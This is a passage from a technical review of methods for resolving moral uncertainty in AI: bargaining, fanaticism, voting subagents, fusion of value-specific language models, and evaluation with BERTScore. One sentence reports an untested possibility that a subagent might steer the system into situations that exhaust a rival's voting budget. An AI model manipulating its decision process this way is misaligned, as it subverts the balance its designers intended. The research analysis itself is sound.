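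A larger difficulty is deciding how much to put on the agenda. If the parliament takes up one small decision at a time, majority preferences can form cycles, and delegates can't concede an issue they care little about in exchange for one they care about a lot. If it takes up every decision at once, the problem becomes too complicated to solve. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament, which may be enough for a person, but a programmer has to write an explicit rule.

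### Bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined debate with a formula from bargaining theory. Let uᵢ(a) be theory i's score for option a, pᵢ its credence, and dᵢ the score it would get if the theories failed to agree. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the option that maximizes

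Π (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

This means raising each theory's gain over disagreement to the power of the theory's credence and multiplying the results. If disagreement would leave each clinic agent with its worst score, P gets 0.6^0.40 × 0.6^0.35 × 1^0.25 = 0.68 on the 0–1 scales. T gets 0 because the duty agent gains nothing from it, and K gets 0 because the outcome agent gains nothing. Using the outcome agent's original scale would multiply all three products by the same number, so units don't affect the choice.

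The formula favours options that give every theory a decent share. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, each of two theories scores its own favourite option at 1, the other's favourite at 0, and a third option at 0.7. Bargaining selects the third option whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Expected choiceworthiness with 0–1 scales selects it over the same range, so the two methods are more similar than their origins suggest.

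But theories don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Someone has to choose the disagreement point, and the choice can change the answer. If the clinic agents fall back on the 40–35–25 lottery instead of their worst scores, and may also agree on lotteries, the formula assigns a probability of about 98% to P and 2% to T. The outcome agent has the least to gain from a deal on P, which strengthens its bargaining position.

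Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are also suspicious of the formula's tendency to favor compromise. Many donors who are torn between relieving poverty and helping animals want to split their money. Bargaining can justify that, but it counts tossing a suitably weighted coin and sending everything to one cause as equally good, which few people who want to split the money would accept.

Their most serious objection is the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a fixed sum either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories. The first slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours the extinction project. The second slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing. If Jenny bargains over both decisions together, she lets the two die and funds the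 extinction project, which scores 9 on both theories. If she takes the decisions separately, under the formula she tosses a coin for each, and the expected score on each theory is 0.

Other methods share this problem with bargaining. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that several rules that avoid comparing values across theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite series. These rules include following the favourite theory, the Borda count and variance normalization. The problem matters a good deal for machines because they often make many small choices in a row.

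Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a different kind of bargaining. In their "moral marketplace", each theory has a representative who controls a share of the decision-maker's resources, in proportion to the theory's credence, and trades only if the theory benefits. In one example, Jane is torn between a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. If she splits her savings between a fertility project and a contraception project, their effects would cancel out. Malaria nets are a better use of the money under both theories, so the representatives agree to spend everything on nets. When no trade would benefit both theories, each representative spends its own share, and Jane splits her money.

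For choices that can't be split, a lottery decides which theory to follow, and each theory's chance of winning equals the person's credence in it. Suppose someone has 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two people. If no deal is available, the lottery would have them push him one time in ten. One of the three authors finds that plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". An alternative version skips the lottery and always takes the option most likely to win it. For the small-worlds problem, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest bargaining over whatever plans the person can decide on now. Jenny could decide both questions together, so she should. For a program, the plans available depend on how far ahead it looks, which a designer can at least specify.

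In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than at least one form of expected choiceworthiness. The published 2024 version of their paper leaves open which is better.

### Fanaticism

The duty agent's 0 for T might mean that telling the partner is forbidden. A designer could represent the prohibition by changing that score to −1,000,000. On raw scores, the expected choiceworthiness of T would then fall from 40 to −349,960, and P would win. This may be acceptable, since the duty agent has a credence of 0.35 and P is a sensible second best.

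If the duty agent's credence drops to 0.01 and the rest is divided between the other two in the same proportions as before, the outcome agent gets 0.61 and the care agent 0.38. Without the prohibition, T would win by 60.9 to 40.4. With it, T scores about −9,939 and P still wins. The duty agent keeps its veto until its credence falls below roughly 1 in 48,000. Philosophers call this fanaticism, meaning that a theory with very little credence controls the decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory.

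*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) calls a rule k-fanatical if, for any set of theories and any set of options, new theories with a total credence of at most k can be added that determine the final ranking and override the rest. The paper proves that expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k above zero.

Their example is a firefighting robot that can either save one person it sees in a burning room or break down the door of another room, whose four residents have a 50% chance of being at home. Under utilitarianism, which has a credence of 0.99, the closed room is slightly better, scoring −1 against −2 for the open room. Under deontology, which has a credence of 0.01, the closed room scores −10,000 and the open room −1,000. The expected values are −100.99 for the closed room and −11.98 for the open one, so the robot goes to the person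 it can see, and deontology determines the choice despite having only 1% of the credence.

Szabo and colleagues propose two remedies from statistics. A *trimmed mean* drops an option's lowest and highest scores, up to a fixed share of the credence at each end, and adds up the rest. The *highest median* uses only the middle score, the one with half of the credence on either side.

With the original clinic credences, the medians are 0 for T, 10 for P and 4 for K, so P wins. Changing the duty agent's 0 to minus one million doesn't affect the medians, because that score was already the lowest. Szabo and colleagues prove that the highest-median rule is not fanatical for any k below 0.5.

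The drawback appears when the duty agent has a credence of only 0.01. The outcome agent then has 0.61, more than half of the total, so its score is the median for every option. T wins with 100, and would still win if the care agent, with a credence of 0.38, also scored it at minus one million. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding fanaticism has this drawback, and lean towards moderate trimming instead. That requires choosing how much to trim, which can be awkward. In the clinic case with the original credences and the prohibition, trimming less than 0.35 at each end gives P, trimming between 0.35 and 0.40 gives T, and trimming 0.40 or more gives P again.

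These remedies also assume that the theories share a scale, since a median compares one theory's number with another's. Normalization limits fanaticism without this assumption. If a designer puts the duty agent's new scores on a 0–1 scale, T gets 0, K gets 1 and P gets 0.999996. The agent can no longer overwhelm the others, but its preference for K over P almost disappears.

A good rule may not have to avoid fanaticism altogether. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, notes that expected choiceworthiness inherits the problem from the standard way of handling ordinary risk. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes her life to helping them, because there are about 10¹⁹ of them alive at any time. Many people find that excessive, but they may also think that someone nearly certain of consequentialism should hesitate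 to kill one person for a modestly greater good. In both cases a doubtful theory prevails because its stakes are high, and no one has found an uncontroversial line between them. A more practical worry for a system that answers to the public is that whoever assigns the largest numbers gains control of it.

### Ethical theories as competing subagents

Ecoffet and Lehman adapted these rules to reinforcement learning, where each choice leads to others. Their method estimates each theory's total future score after a given action, assuming that the combined system, not that theory alone, will make the later choices. Without that assumption, the estimates would be too high.

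Their first method, Nash voting, turns the theories into subagents that compete for control. At each step, every subagent votes for or against each available action, with votes of any size. The system multiplies each vote by the credence of the subagent's theory and takes the action with the highest total. It also deducts the size of each vote from the subagent's budget, which has to last until the end of the episode. All subagents start with the same budget, and each learns through training how to spend it to its own advantage. The method gives theories influence in proportion to their credence without comparing their scores.

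In their grid worlds, a trolley moves one square to the right each step, towards X people on the track. If the agent reaches a switch in time, the trolley turns onto another track and hits someone else. In some versions, the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only the people the agent harms by acting.

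In the basic version, the number of people on the track, X, did not affect the outcome of Nash voting, a flaw Ecoffet and Lehman call *stakes insensitivity*. If X is 1, utilitarianism favors neither action and deontology should prevail. If X is very large, even a modest credence in utilitarianism should be enough for the agent to throw the switch. But each subagent gained by spending its whole budget on its preferred action, however slight the preference, so the theory with more credence always won. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row on one budget, Nash voting became somewhat sensitive to stakes, because a subagent could save votes for a second problem that might matter more.

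The second flaw, *no compromise*, appeared in a version with three choices.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert the trolley into two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is 10, diverting the trolley is a compromise, since it is nearly as good as pushing the man under utilitarianism and much better under deontology. Nash voting never deliberately chose this compromise, because the subagent for the theory with slightly more credence could always force its first choice. When the subagents didn't know during training which opponent they faced, the system sometimes chose the compromise, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the reason it otherwise didn't.

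Ecoffet and Lehman's second method, variance voting, avoids tactical voting. The system normalizes each theory's estimated scores by variance, weights them by credence and adds them up. With equal credences and X = 10, treating the table as a single choice gives 0.49 for diverting the trolley, −0.21 for doing nothing and −0.27 for pushing the man. In the experiments, variance voting chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close. It was also sensitive to stakes. Because it averages each theory's variance over all the situations the agent encounters, a case with unusually many people on the track stands out against the theory's usual range.

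Variance voting shares the weakness of normalization that the online posting exposed in the clinic example. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button with a value of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Pressing it was never the best choice under either theory, but its presence often changed the decision from throwing the switch to doing nothing. In a single-choice calculation with ten people on the track and equal credences, the theories tie without the button, but with it deontology's preference counts more than three times as much as utilitarianism's. The button did not affect Nash voting. Ecoffet and Lehman connect this trade-off between the voting methods to Arrow's impossibility theorem and don't say which method is better overall.

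Of the two, variance voting looks like the better starting point, because a designer can check the list of options for absurd ones more easily than predict how subagents will bargain. Nash voting was often unstable in training. Ecoffet and Lehman also raise the possibility, which they didn't test, that a subagent might steer the system into situations where a rival has a lot to lose, to make the rival use up its budget. Either method can accept new credences without retraining if the system was trained on many different ones. But the worlds were tiny and the researchers wrote the scores by hand. The experiments are good evidence about how the voting rules behave, but they don't address how to get reliable moral scores.

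### From formulas to language models

Takeshita and colleagues took their scores from trained language models. Their procedure, which follows a 2017 proposal by Kyle Bogosian, combines several of the rules above. It first merges any theories that share a scale, and it uses a form of the Borda count for theories that only rank options. It then divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation and adds them up, weighted by credence.

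The methods for scoring actions under each theory were partly improvised. The deontology model received each action together with the phrase "I am a human" and returned the probability that the action was permissible. The virtue model matched each action to the closest of 695 character traits and scored it by how positive or negative that word sounded. An action matched to "brave" would therefore score well even if the situation didn't call for bravery.

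Takeshita and colleagues asked three doctoral students in philosophy to compare the combined system with Delphi, a model trained directly on ordinary moral opinions. The combined system matched the students' judgments on 14 of 16 pairs of actions and Delphi did so on 13, which is no real difference. All three students thought that neither system would help an expert, and two thought that neither would help anyone else, because neither gave reasons. The researchers had hoped that showing each theory's verdict would serve as an explanation.

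The system predicted commonsense judgments better than any of its members, but this is only weak evidence about expected choiceworthiness itself. Bogosian wanted to measure a theory's standard deviation over a broad set of representative actions, so that a choice could count as important or unimportant by that theory's standards. Takeshita and colleagues found such a set too hard to select and used only the options under consideration. When there are two options, this gives every theory that isn't indifferent the same gap between the options' scores, so with equal credences the calculation is equivalent to a majority vote.

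Later work has moved away from a single fixed formula. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets stakeholders rank theories, with ties allowed. The planner satisfies higher-ranked theories first but needs another method to settle ties, such as comparing the arguments for each plan. In one example, a utilitarian theory favours stealing insulin, while an absolutist theory favours waiting. Ranking avoids the need for a common scale but has many of the same problems as following a favourite theory. If the clinic ranked the outcome agent first, the assistant would tell the partner however strongly the other two agents objected. Szabo and Modgil keep the credences but let them vary with the context.

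*MET* (2026) leaves the choice of rule to a language model. A prompt describes a situation and lists ways to handle moral uncertainty, including committing to one theory, choosing the most probable answer, maximizing expected value, and choosing the least harmful outcome. The model selects the ones it rates as suitable. This is flexible, and nobody has to write a table of scores. But in the clinic example, committing to the most credible theory means telling the partner, while maximizing expected value on normalized scores means pressing the patient. A model that can pick its rule after reading the case can therefore justify either verdict with a recognized method.

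## Fusing the answers of value-specific language models

Voting rules need a list of options and a score for each one. A language model asked about the clinic's infected patient writes a paragraph instead, and five models write five paragraphs, which may overlap or contradict each other. Three systems introduced since 2024 turn such paragraphs into one reply. Djallel Bouneffouf of IBM co-authored all three. They are fairly easy to compare because they share a starting model, a set of five moral foundations and a source of test questions.

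### An aggregator that writes the reply

In Dognin and colleagues' system, a sixth model called the contextual aggregator writes the reply using the question, the five agents' answers and the user's moral profile.

In theory, the best reply has the highest Σ cᵢrᵢ, where rᵢ is how well the reply fits value i and cᵢ is that value's weight in the user's profile. Suppose a user's profile has weights of 0.8 for care and 0.2 for loyalty. A reply that scores 0.9 on care and 0.3 on loyalty gets 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. A reply with those scores swapped gets 0.42.

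However, Dognin and colleagues trained the aggregator to reproduce the annotators' revised replies in the Moral Integrity Corpus, not to maximize this sum. The profile therefore affects the reply only if the aggregator learned from about 91,000 examples how profiles relate to answers. The simplest way to check would be to change the profile, keep the question the same and see whether the reply changes, but Dognin and colleagues do not report doing this.

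The researchers evaluated the system with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and phrases a reply shares with a reference answer. The trained aggregator scored highest. They also gave the agents' answers to an ordinary chat model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and told it to combine them. That version scored lowest, below the same chat model given a few example answers and no agents.

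So the agents' answers did not help an aggregator that had no special training. The trained aggregator did better, but its training included tens of thousands of answers in the style of the ones it was graded against. To tell whether the agents' answers also helped, we would need to test a model that has the same training but is not given those answers as input. If it did equally well, the five agents would be contributing nothing.

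A 2025 version, *Contextual Value Alignment*, combines only the responses best suited to the user's input. Its results appear below as baselines for the later systems.

### Cutting answers into moral units

The March 2026 system from Wu and colleagues, VAS-CFA (Value Alignment System using Combinatorial Fusion Analysis), works with moral units, which are parts of an answer that each make a single moral claim. GPT-4.1 nano, a small general-purpose model, splits each agent's answer into these units. In one case, the care agent advised a parent to prioritize intelligence so that the child would grow up healthy and prosperous. GPT-4.1 nano split this into three units, about intelligence, health and prosperity.

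The system pools the units from all five agents, and a classifier scores each unit on each of the five values. Wu and colleagues trained the classifier on the corpus's reference answers and their value labels. Its input includes the unit but not the question, so its scores can't reflect whether the unit answers the question.

The units now form the rows of a table and the values form its columns, much like the clinic table. There are 26 ways to choose two or more of the five columns: 10 pairs, 10 triples, 5 sets of four and the full set. For each choice, VAS-CFA combines the columns in four ways:

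- It averages the scores.
- It averages the ranks.
- It averages the scores, weighting each column by its diversity strength, which is how far the shape of its scoring differs from the others on average.
- It averages the ranks, weighting each column by 1 divided by its diversity strength.

The weighted average of scores gives an unusual column more influence, while the weighted average of ranks gives it less. With the three skating judges from earlier, the unusual third judge would have just under half the influence on the weighted scores but about 22% on the weighted ranks.

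The weights hardly changed the results. Wu and colleagues graded the system with BERTScore, which measures similarity to the reference answer. Adding the weights raised the BERTScore from 0.8831 to 0.8832 when combining scores and from 0.8847 to 0.8849 when combining ranks. Using ranks instead of scores made a slightly larger difference, which Wu and colleagues attribute to cognitive diversity between the agents. But if cognitive diversity was important, using it as a weight should have helped more.

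A more serious problem is that VAS-CFA picks its answer using the same human-revised reference answer it is graded against. Each of the four methods has 26 combined rankings and so up to 26 candidate units. Wu and colleagues write that they compare these "against the human-revised answer and retain the single best unit". VAS-CFA then rewrites that unit as a reply to the user.

Taken literally, this procedure scores VAS-CFA on the best of 26 answers, while each single agent had only one attempt. The advantage may be small, because many of the 26 rankings probably have the same unit at the top. But a system that answers real users has no reference answer for picking the best ranking, so 0.8849 is not a fair estimate of how well VAS-CFA would do on a new question.

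### Expansion and reduction

The August 2026 system, MCF-CVA (Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion for Contextual Value Alignment), repeats the combining step. It works as follows:

1. The five agents answer the question, and GPT-4.1 nano cuts their answers into moral units.
2. The system forms every possible pair of units. For example, 14 units make 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs.
3. The classifier scores each pair on the five values, which gives five scoring systems.
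4. In the expansion step, the system combines these in 26 × 4 = 104 ways.
5. In the reduction step, it keeps the five combinations with the highest diversity strength and discards the other 99.
6. It repeats the expansion and reduction until the highest diversity strength is below 0.05 or it has completed six layers.
7. It averages the ranks from the last five scoring systems, and GPT-4.1 nano turns the top pair into a reply.

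Wu and colleagues chose pairs because a pool of single units would often be too small to rank reliably, while triples would take much more computing and make the length of the reply harder to control. However, pairing could put conflicting units together, such as "warn the partner" and "keep the patient's secret", and no step checks for this.

The system also no longer uses the user's moral profile, so a user who cares most about loyalty has no way to tell it so. The number of layers is the main thing that varies with the context. Of 11,375 test questions, 14% stopped at the first layer, 48% stopped at the second and fewer than 1% reached the sixth.

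The reduction step is the least convincing part. It selects scoring systems for being unusual, without testing whether they are any good. It also doesn't reliably preserve variety, because diversity strength measures how far a system is from all the others, not how far the five selected systems are from one another. If 99 of the 104 combinations share one curve and the other five share a different one, those five have the highest diversity strength, so the step keeps them and stops with five identical curves.

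Wu and colleagues observe that diversity usually falls from layer to layer. Some of this drop is expected because averages tend to be more alike than the things they average, so it doesn't show that the moral perspectives have reached agreement. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of how diversity changes over the layers or when the process will converge.

In their worked example, the question is what the world would look like if global recycling had never begun in the 1990s. The authority agent writes about weaker regulation, the loyalty agent about less cooperation between nations, and the sanctity agent about the purity of land and water. The system uses none of this in its reply. The winning pair combines a unit from the care agent's answer, that pollution would be much higher, with one from the fairness agent's, that recycling helps conserve the shared environment.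 The reference answer is "There could be a lot of pollution. Recycling helps conserve the environment."

The reply therefore matches the reference very well, but it contains nothing from three of the five values and very little that is specific to care or fairness. The claim attributed to the fairness agent also differs from what it wrote, which was that without recycling there would be fewer efforts to conserve the environment. GPT-4.1 nano, the model that cuts up the answers, turned this into a positive statement and added that recycling works "by reducing waste and reusing materials", so some of the wording that helped the reply match the reference did not come from a moral agent.

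### The scores

The table shows the average BERTScore of each system on the test questions.

| System | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Weakest single agent (care) | 0.8533 |
| Best single agent (loyalty) | 0.8663 |
| Five agents debating for two rounds | 0.8698 |
| Contextual aggregator, better of two 2025 versions | 0.8754 |
| VAS-CFA | 0.8849 |
| MCF-CVA, one layer | 0.9007 |
| MCF-CVA, up to six layers | 0.9098 |

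MCF-CVA has the highest average, and on most questions it also beats whichever single agent did best. Unlike VAS-CFA's, its procedure doesn't use the reference answer to make the final choice. The worked examples make this less clear, because they report the best-scoring combination at each layer, and identifying that combination requires the reference answer.

In one of these examples, the best combination scored 0.8621 at the first layer, 0.8659 at the second, 0.8596 at the third and fourth, and 0.8659 at the fifth, so the last three layers did not improve on the second. Over the whole test set, using more than one layer added 0.0091, about a fifth of the total improvement over the best single agent.

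Wu and colleagues also removed parts of MCF-CVA to see which ones mattered.

| Version | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Merge the five whole answers | 0.8621 |
| Two random pairs of units | 0.8701 |
| One random pair | 0.8827 |
| Top two pairs | 0.8936 |
| Top pair, without rewriting it | 0.9075 |
| Top pair (the full system) | 0.9098 |

Merging the whole answers did worse than using the loyalty agent alone, and Dognin and colleagues' untrained aggregator also did poorly. The merging result is reasonable evidence that asking a language model to summarize five moral answers doesn't help, at least by these measures.

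Without any fusion, a random pair of units scores 0.0164 above the best single agent, a gain equal to 38% of the full system's improvement. The pair also comes within 0.0022 of VAS-CFA, which ranked its units in 104 ways and used the reference answer. A designer could therefore get much of the benefit by splitting the answers into units and picking two at random.

The likely reason is length. Wu and colleagues note that the reference answers are usually short and contain one or two moral ideas, while the agents write longer answers covering several themes. Two units is about the right length to match a reference answer. Using the top two pairs instead of one lowers the score by 0.0162, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra material acts as noise.

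Length can't explain everything, because the top pair beats a random pair by 0.0271 and both contain two units. The ranking seems to select pairs closer to the reference. It is less clear that the multiple moral perspectives are responsible. The classifier was trained on reference answers, so it might score statements higher for resembling them in style, whatever values they express. It would help to test one version that ranks the pairs by a single value and another that uses five agents trained on the same value. If either scored about 0.91, the improvement in the replies would not come from the moral differences between the agents.

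The fusion step combines the classifier's scores rather than the agents' own judgments, so it could run just as well on sentences from one ordinary chatbot.

### What similarity to a reference answer measures

BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers. It matches each word in the reply with the most similar word in the reference, and vice versa. The F1 version balances the two directions. BERTScore can recognize paraphrases that ROUGE often misses.

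The raw scores occupy a narrow range near the top of the scale. To make them easier to read, *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the measure, calculates an average score b for pairs of random sentences and rescales each result:

rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested the measure on questions from AskReddit, the forum that also supplied the questions in the Moral Integrity Corpus. Five language models scored between 85.3% and 86.6% against people's real replies. When each question's replies were paired with an answer to a different question, the score was still about 84%. The single moral agents scored 0.853 to 0.866, much the same range as the five models.

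The floor in Wu and colleagues' tests may be different, because they compare each reply with one reference answer, while Krishnappa and colleagues took the best match among many. If the floor were 0.84, rescaling would put the best single agent at 0.16 and MCF-CVA at 0.44, a larger gap than the one between their raw scores. So MCF-CVA's replies are probably much closer to the reference answers than those of any single agent.

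But an answer can score close to the reference for irrelevant reasons, such as its length. In Krishnappa and colleagues' study, the differences between models mostly reflected answer length. The largest F1 gap between two models fell from about half a standard deviation to about a tenth after they adjusted for length. No one has made this adjustment for moral ensembles, where the compared systems write replies of very different lengths.

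BERTScore can also disagree with human judgment. Ziems and colleagues used it to grade models that wrote moral rules for the exchanges in their corpus. A rule picked at random scored 89.60, and the best model scored 93.52. BART scored 91.86, but people rated the relevance of its rules at only 2.44 out of 5, about the same as the random rules. A version of GPT-2 scored 90.91, and people rated its rules 3.64. A model can therefore score one point higher, about the gain from MCF-CVA's extra layers, and still be rated worse by people.

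Measures of this kind can also miss negation, which is especially serious for moral advice. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the example of "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work", which such measures are likely to rate as very similar. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews experiments in which scores stayed fairly high after researchers negated a sentence. In the clinic case, "You should tell the partner" and "You should not tell the partner" would score as near-matches although they give opposite advice.

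Even a perfect measure of similarity would depend on the reference answers. Each was written by a single annotator with their own moral rule in mind, and the rules for one exchange could conflict, as they did for the chatbot that smoked marijuana. MCF-CVA has no information about which annotator's answer it will be compared with, so the scoring partly rewards answers that most of the annotators would accept.

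The agents are also all fine-tuned versions of an old chat model, OpenAssistant's *oasst-sft-4-pythia-12b-epoch-3.5* (2023), released in April 2023, while newer models split up their answers and write the final reply. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a current model, told to reply in one or two sentences, would do as well as the whole ensemble. None of these three studies had people judge the replies, and Wu and colleagues describe human evaluation as essential future work. The results show that MCF-CVA is good at producing text like the corpus's short answers, but they are weak evidence that its moral judgments are better.

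### More layers, lower accuracy

Wu and colleagues also tried the method on the Commonsense Morality test, which labels one answer to each question as correct. The test describes an action, and the system has to predict whether people would call it clearly wrong. The ensemble consisted of the two language models and three simpler programs described earlier, none of which represented a particular value.

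| Layer | Best single member | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.70% | 93.31% |
| 2 | 89.88% | 92.43% |
| 3 (final) | 91.66% | 92.20% |

The first combination averaged the scores of one language model and two of the simpler programs, and it cut the error rate from 10.3% to 6.7%. After that, each layer made the best combination slightly worse. The members improved, but they also became more alike, so combining them helped less. The final result was still better than the 90.4% accuracy that an earlier study had reported for a single language model.

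This is the better-designed of the two evaluations, because it counts a wrong verdict as wrong even if its wording resembles the correct one. It supports combining classifiers that make different kinds of errors but counts against adding layers, and it doesn't test moral diversity. All the percentages may be somewhat too high, since choosing the best of 104 combinations after seeing the results favours those that did well by chance.

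### Learning how to read each model's ratings

In the clinic example, there was no good way to compare a score from the outcome agent with one from the duty agent. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) partly address this problem in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* by learning from many cases how each model uses the scale.

They took 42,501 personal dilemmas from Reddit and had a language model summarize each one neutrally. Several models then rated how acceptable the behaviour was, from 0 to 1, according to five standards: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. For each dilemma and standard, the method assumes a hidden answer, either acceptable or unacceptable. It also assumes that each model's ratings cluster around a higher average when the hidden answer is "acceptable" than when it is "unacceptable".

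Neither the hidden answers nor the averages are known at the start, so the method alternates between estimating each, a procedure called expectation-maximization. It starts by guessing each model's averages and using them to calculate the probability that each dilemma is acceptable. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the averages, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

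In the main experiment, GPT-3.5's ratings averaged 0.55 for acceptable cases and 0.27 for unacceptable ones. GPT-4o mini's ratings averaged higher, at 0.66 and 0.42. Based on the estimated averages and spreads, GPT-3.5 is about 8 times as likely to give a 0.6 to an acceptable case as to an unacceptable one, compared with about 2.3 times for GPT-4o mini. If both models give a 0.6, and the case was equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable beforehand, the odds that it is acceptable are about 18 to 1, or a probability of 95%.

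Multiplying the two figures assumes that the models' errors are independent. Since language models tend to make the same mistakes, 95% is probably too high.

To test robustness, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that rated every case 0 or 1 at random. When they averaged the ratings, the consensus followed the fake model more closely than any real one, because its extreme ratings moved the average most. With their method, the fake model had almost no effect, because its ratings were unrelated to the other models' ratings. This is a clear advantage over averaging, but random noise is the easiest kind of error to detect. Because the method judges reliability by agreement, it would still treat models as reliable if most of them shared a bias, and it would discount a lone model that was right.

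Yuan and colleagues then tried to move models that disagreed with the consensus closer to it. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters agreed poorly with the consensus on deontology, scoring 37.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. They adjusted little more than the model's internal representation of the word "deontology", and its score rose to 59.0. On utilitarianism it rose from 41.6 to 49.8. When they added a fifth model to the group, the gains were only about 6 points each.

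In a group of only Llama models, the same treatment lowered the weakest model's agreement from 39.8 to 37.9 on deontology and from 43.1 to 39.1 on utilitarianism. Yuan and colleagues explain that these models agreed too little to provide a meaningful consensus to learn. They regard this as a strength, because the method doesn't create agreement where there is none.

This study has no correct answers, and Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence rather than correctness. The alignment step is harder to justify for an ensemble whose purpose is moral diversity. Training a dissenting model to agree makes sense if the model has misunderstood deontology, but if it has a different and defensible reading, the training removes the diversity the designer wanted.

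The method also combines several models' opinions about each theory separately, so it produces one consensus about what deontology permits and another about what utilitarianism permits. The two consensuses had a correlation of about 0.55, the lowest of any pair of standards, so they often differ. A designer could use the method to build more dependable duty and outcome agents, but would still need one of the rules from moral uncertainty to choose between them.

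### Placing cases among ethical theories

Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, predict which ethical theories best explain a case instead of giving a verdict on it. Each case gets a number for consequentialism, one for virtue ethics and one for deontology, and the three add up to 1. A case with 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 is explained mainly by consequentialism. Each case can be plotted as a point in a triangle, called a simplex, with one theory at each corner.

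Aijaz and colleagues divided each theory into five narrower ones, such as act utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and Stoic virtue ethics. They collected 30 cases for each of the 15 narrower theories, or 450 in all. Most cases came from online discussions, but when the researchers couldn't find enough for one of these theories, they had the language model DeepSeek write some. They also used DeepSeek to generate the three numbers for every case.

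Their system tries to identify which of the 15 theories a case belongs to. It receives the text as a list of 1,920 numbers, along with DeepSeek's three theory scores and facts about the case, such as how severe the consequences were. Three standard classifiers make predictions and a fourth learns how to combine them, an arrangement called a stacked ensemble. None of the classifiers represents a moral view, so the system combines classification methods rather than moral agents.

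The system chose the right theory 88.89% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Accuracy was 85.56% without the theory scores, 81.11% with them but without the facts about the case, and 77.78% with the text alone. These four percentages all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 90, which suggests the test set had 90 cases. If so, the theory scores made a difference of three cases, which could easily be chance. Another concern is that DeepSeek both wrote some of the cases and scored them, so the system may partly be learning how DeepSeek writes a Stoic dilemma.

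Most of the mistakes were confusions between related theories, such as Aristotelian, Confucian and Stoic virtue ethics. Aijaz and colleagues treat the system's uncertainty as a sign of ethical pluralism and suggest passing very uncertain cases to a person. That seems sensible, but the amount of uncertainty depends partly on a setting. They found the system's predictions too spread out across the theories and sharpened them with a standard adjustment, which cut the average entropy, a measure of this spread, from 1.66 to 0.61. The adjustment leaves the top choice for each case unchanged, so the cases became no less ambiguous, but fewer of them would now pass a fixed threshold for being sent to a person.

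Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't resolve conflicts between theories. Its three numbers describe which theory a case brings to mind. Even if the weights in a vote should vary with the situation, as Szabo and Modgil propose, these numbers aren't a sound basis for setting them. The clinic case would probably score high on deontology because it involves a promise of confidentiality, but that doesn't settle whether the promise should outweigh the partner's health.

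## Reaching agreement through argument and deliberation

In deliberation, the agents exchange reasons before the decision and may change their judgments, whereas voting and fusion treat each judgment as final. In the clinic case, the duty agent objects to telling the partner because the clinic promised the patient confidentiality. Suppose the care agent points out that the clinic's consent form makes an exception for serious infections. The duty agent can then withdraw its objection, because the promise never covered this case. A vote before this exchange would have counted the mistaken objection. The agents might also think of a better option than the three on the list, such as having a nurse call the partner with the patient in the room.

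In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, David Doron Yaacov similarly argues against Dognin and colleagues that a system with weights learned from earlier cases can fail in a new one because it "misunderstood what it was scoring in the first place". He cites healthcare research in which structured discussions of difficult cases brought out considerations that staff had overlooked.

Discussion can also make a decision worse. The duty agent might drop a sound objection just because the other two keep repeating their positions. Whether deliberation helps therefore depends on why the agents change their positions.

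### The Jiminy advisor

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) turns the smart home's moral council into a precise procedure without voting. Each stakeholder supplies norms in advance. A *regulative* norm states an obligation, for example, that devices collecting data should protect their users' privacy. A *constitutive* norm states what counts as what, for example, that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there. A *permissive* norm states an exception to an obligation.

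An argument applies norms to the known facts and reaches a conclusion. One argument attacks another if its conclusion rules out the other's conclusion or a step leading to it. An argument can attack another without being attacked in return. An attack normally counts as a defeat unless the argument under attack has higher priority. Facts have the highest priority, and constitutive and permissive norms take priority over obligations.

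The system then looks for sets of arguments in which no argument defeats another. If an outside argument defeats a member of the set, some member must defeat that argument in return. The system keeps the sets that it can't enlarge without breaking these conditions. If two of these sets contain conflicting obligations, there is a dilemma.

In the main example, a smart speaker that collects user data has picked up information about a grave threat to society. Its manufacturer is registered in Norway. The stakeholders are the law, the user and the manufacturer, and their norms produce six arguments.

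| Argument | Whose norms | Conclusion | Defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Law | Comply with the law | Privacy |
| Privacy | User | Protect users' privacy | Law, Report, Collect |
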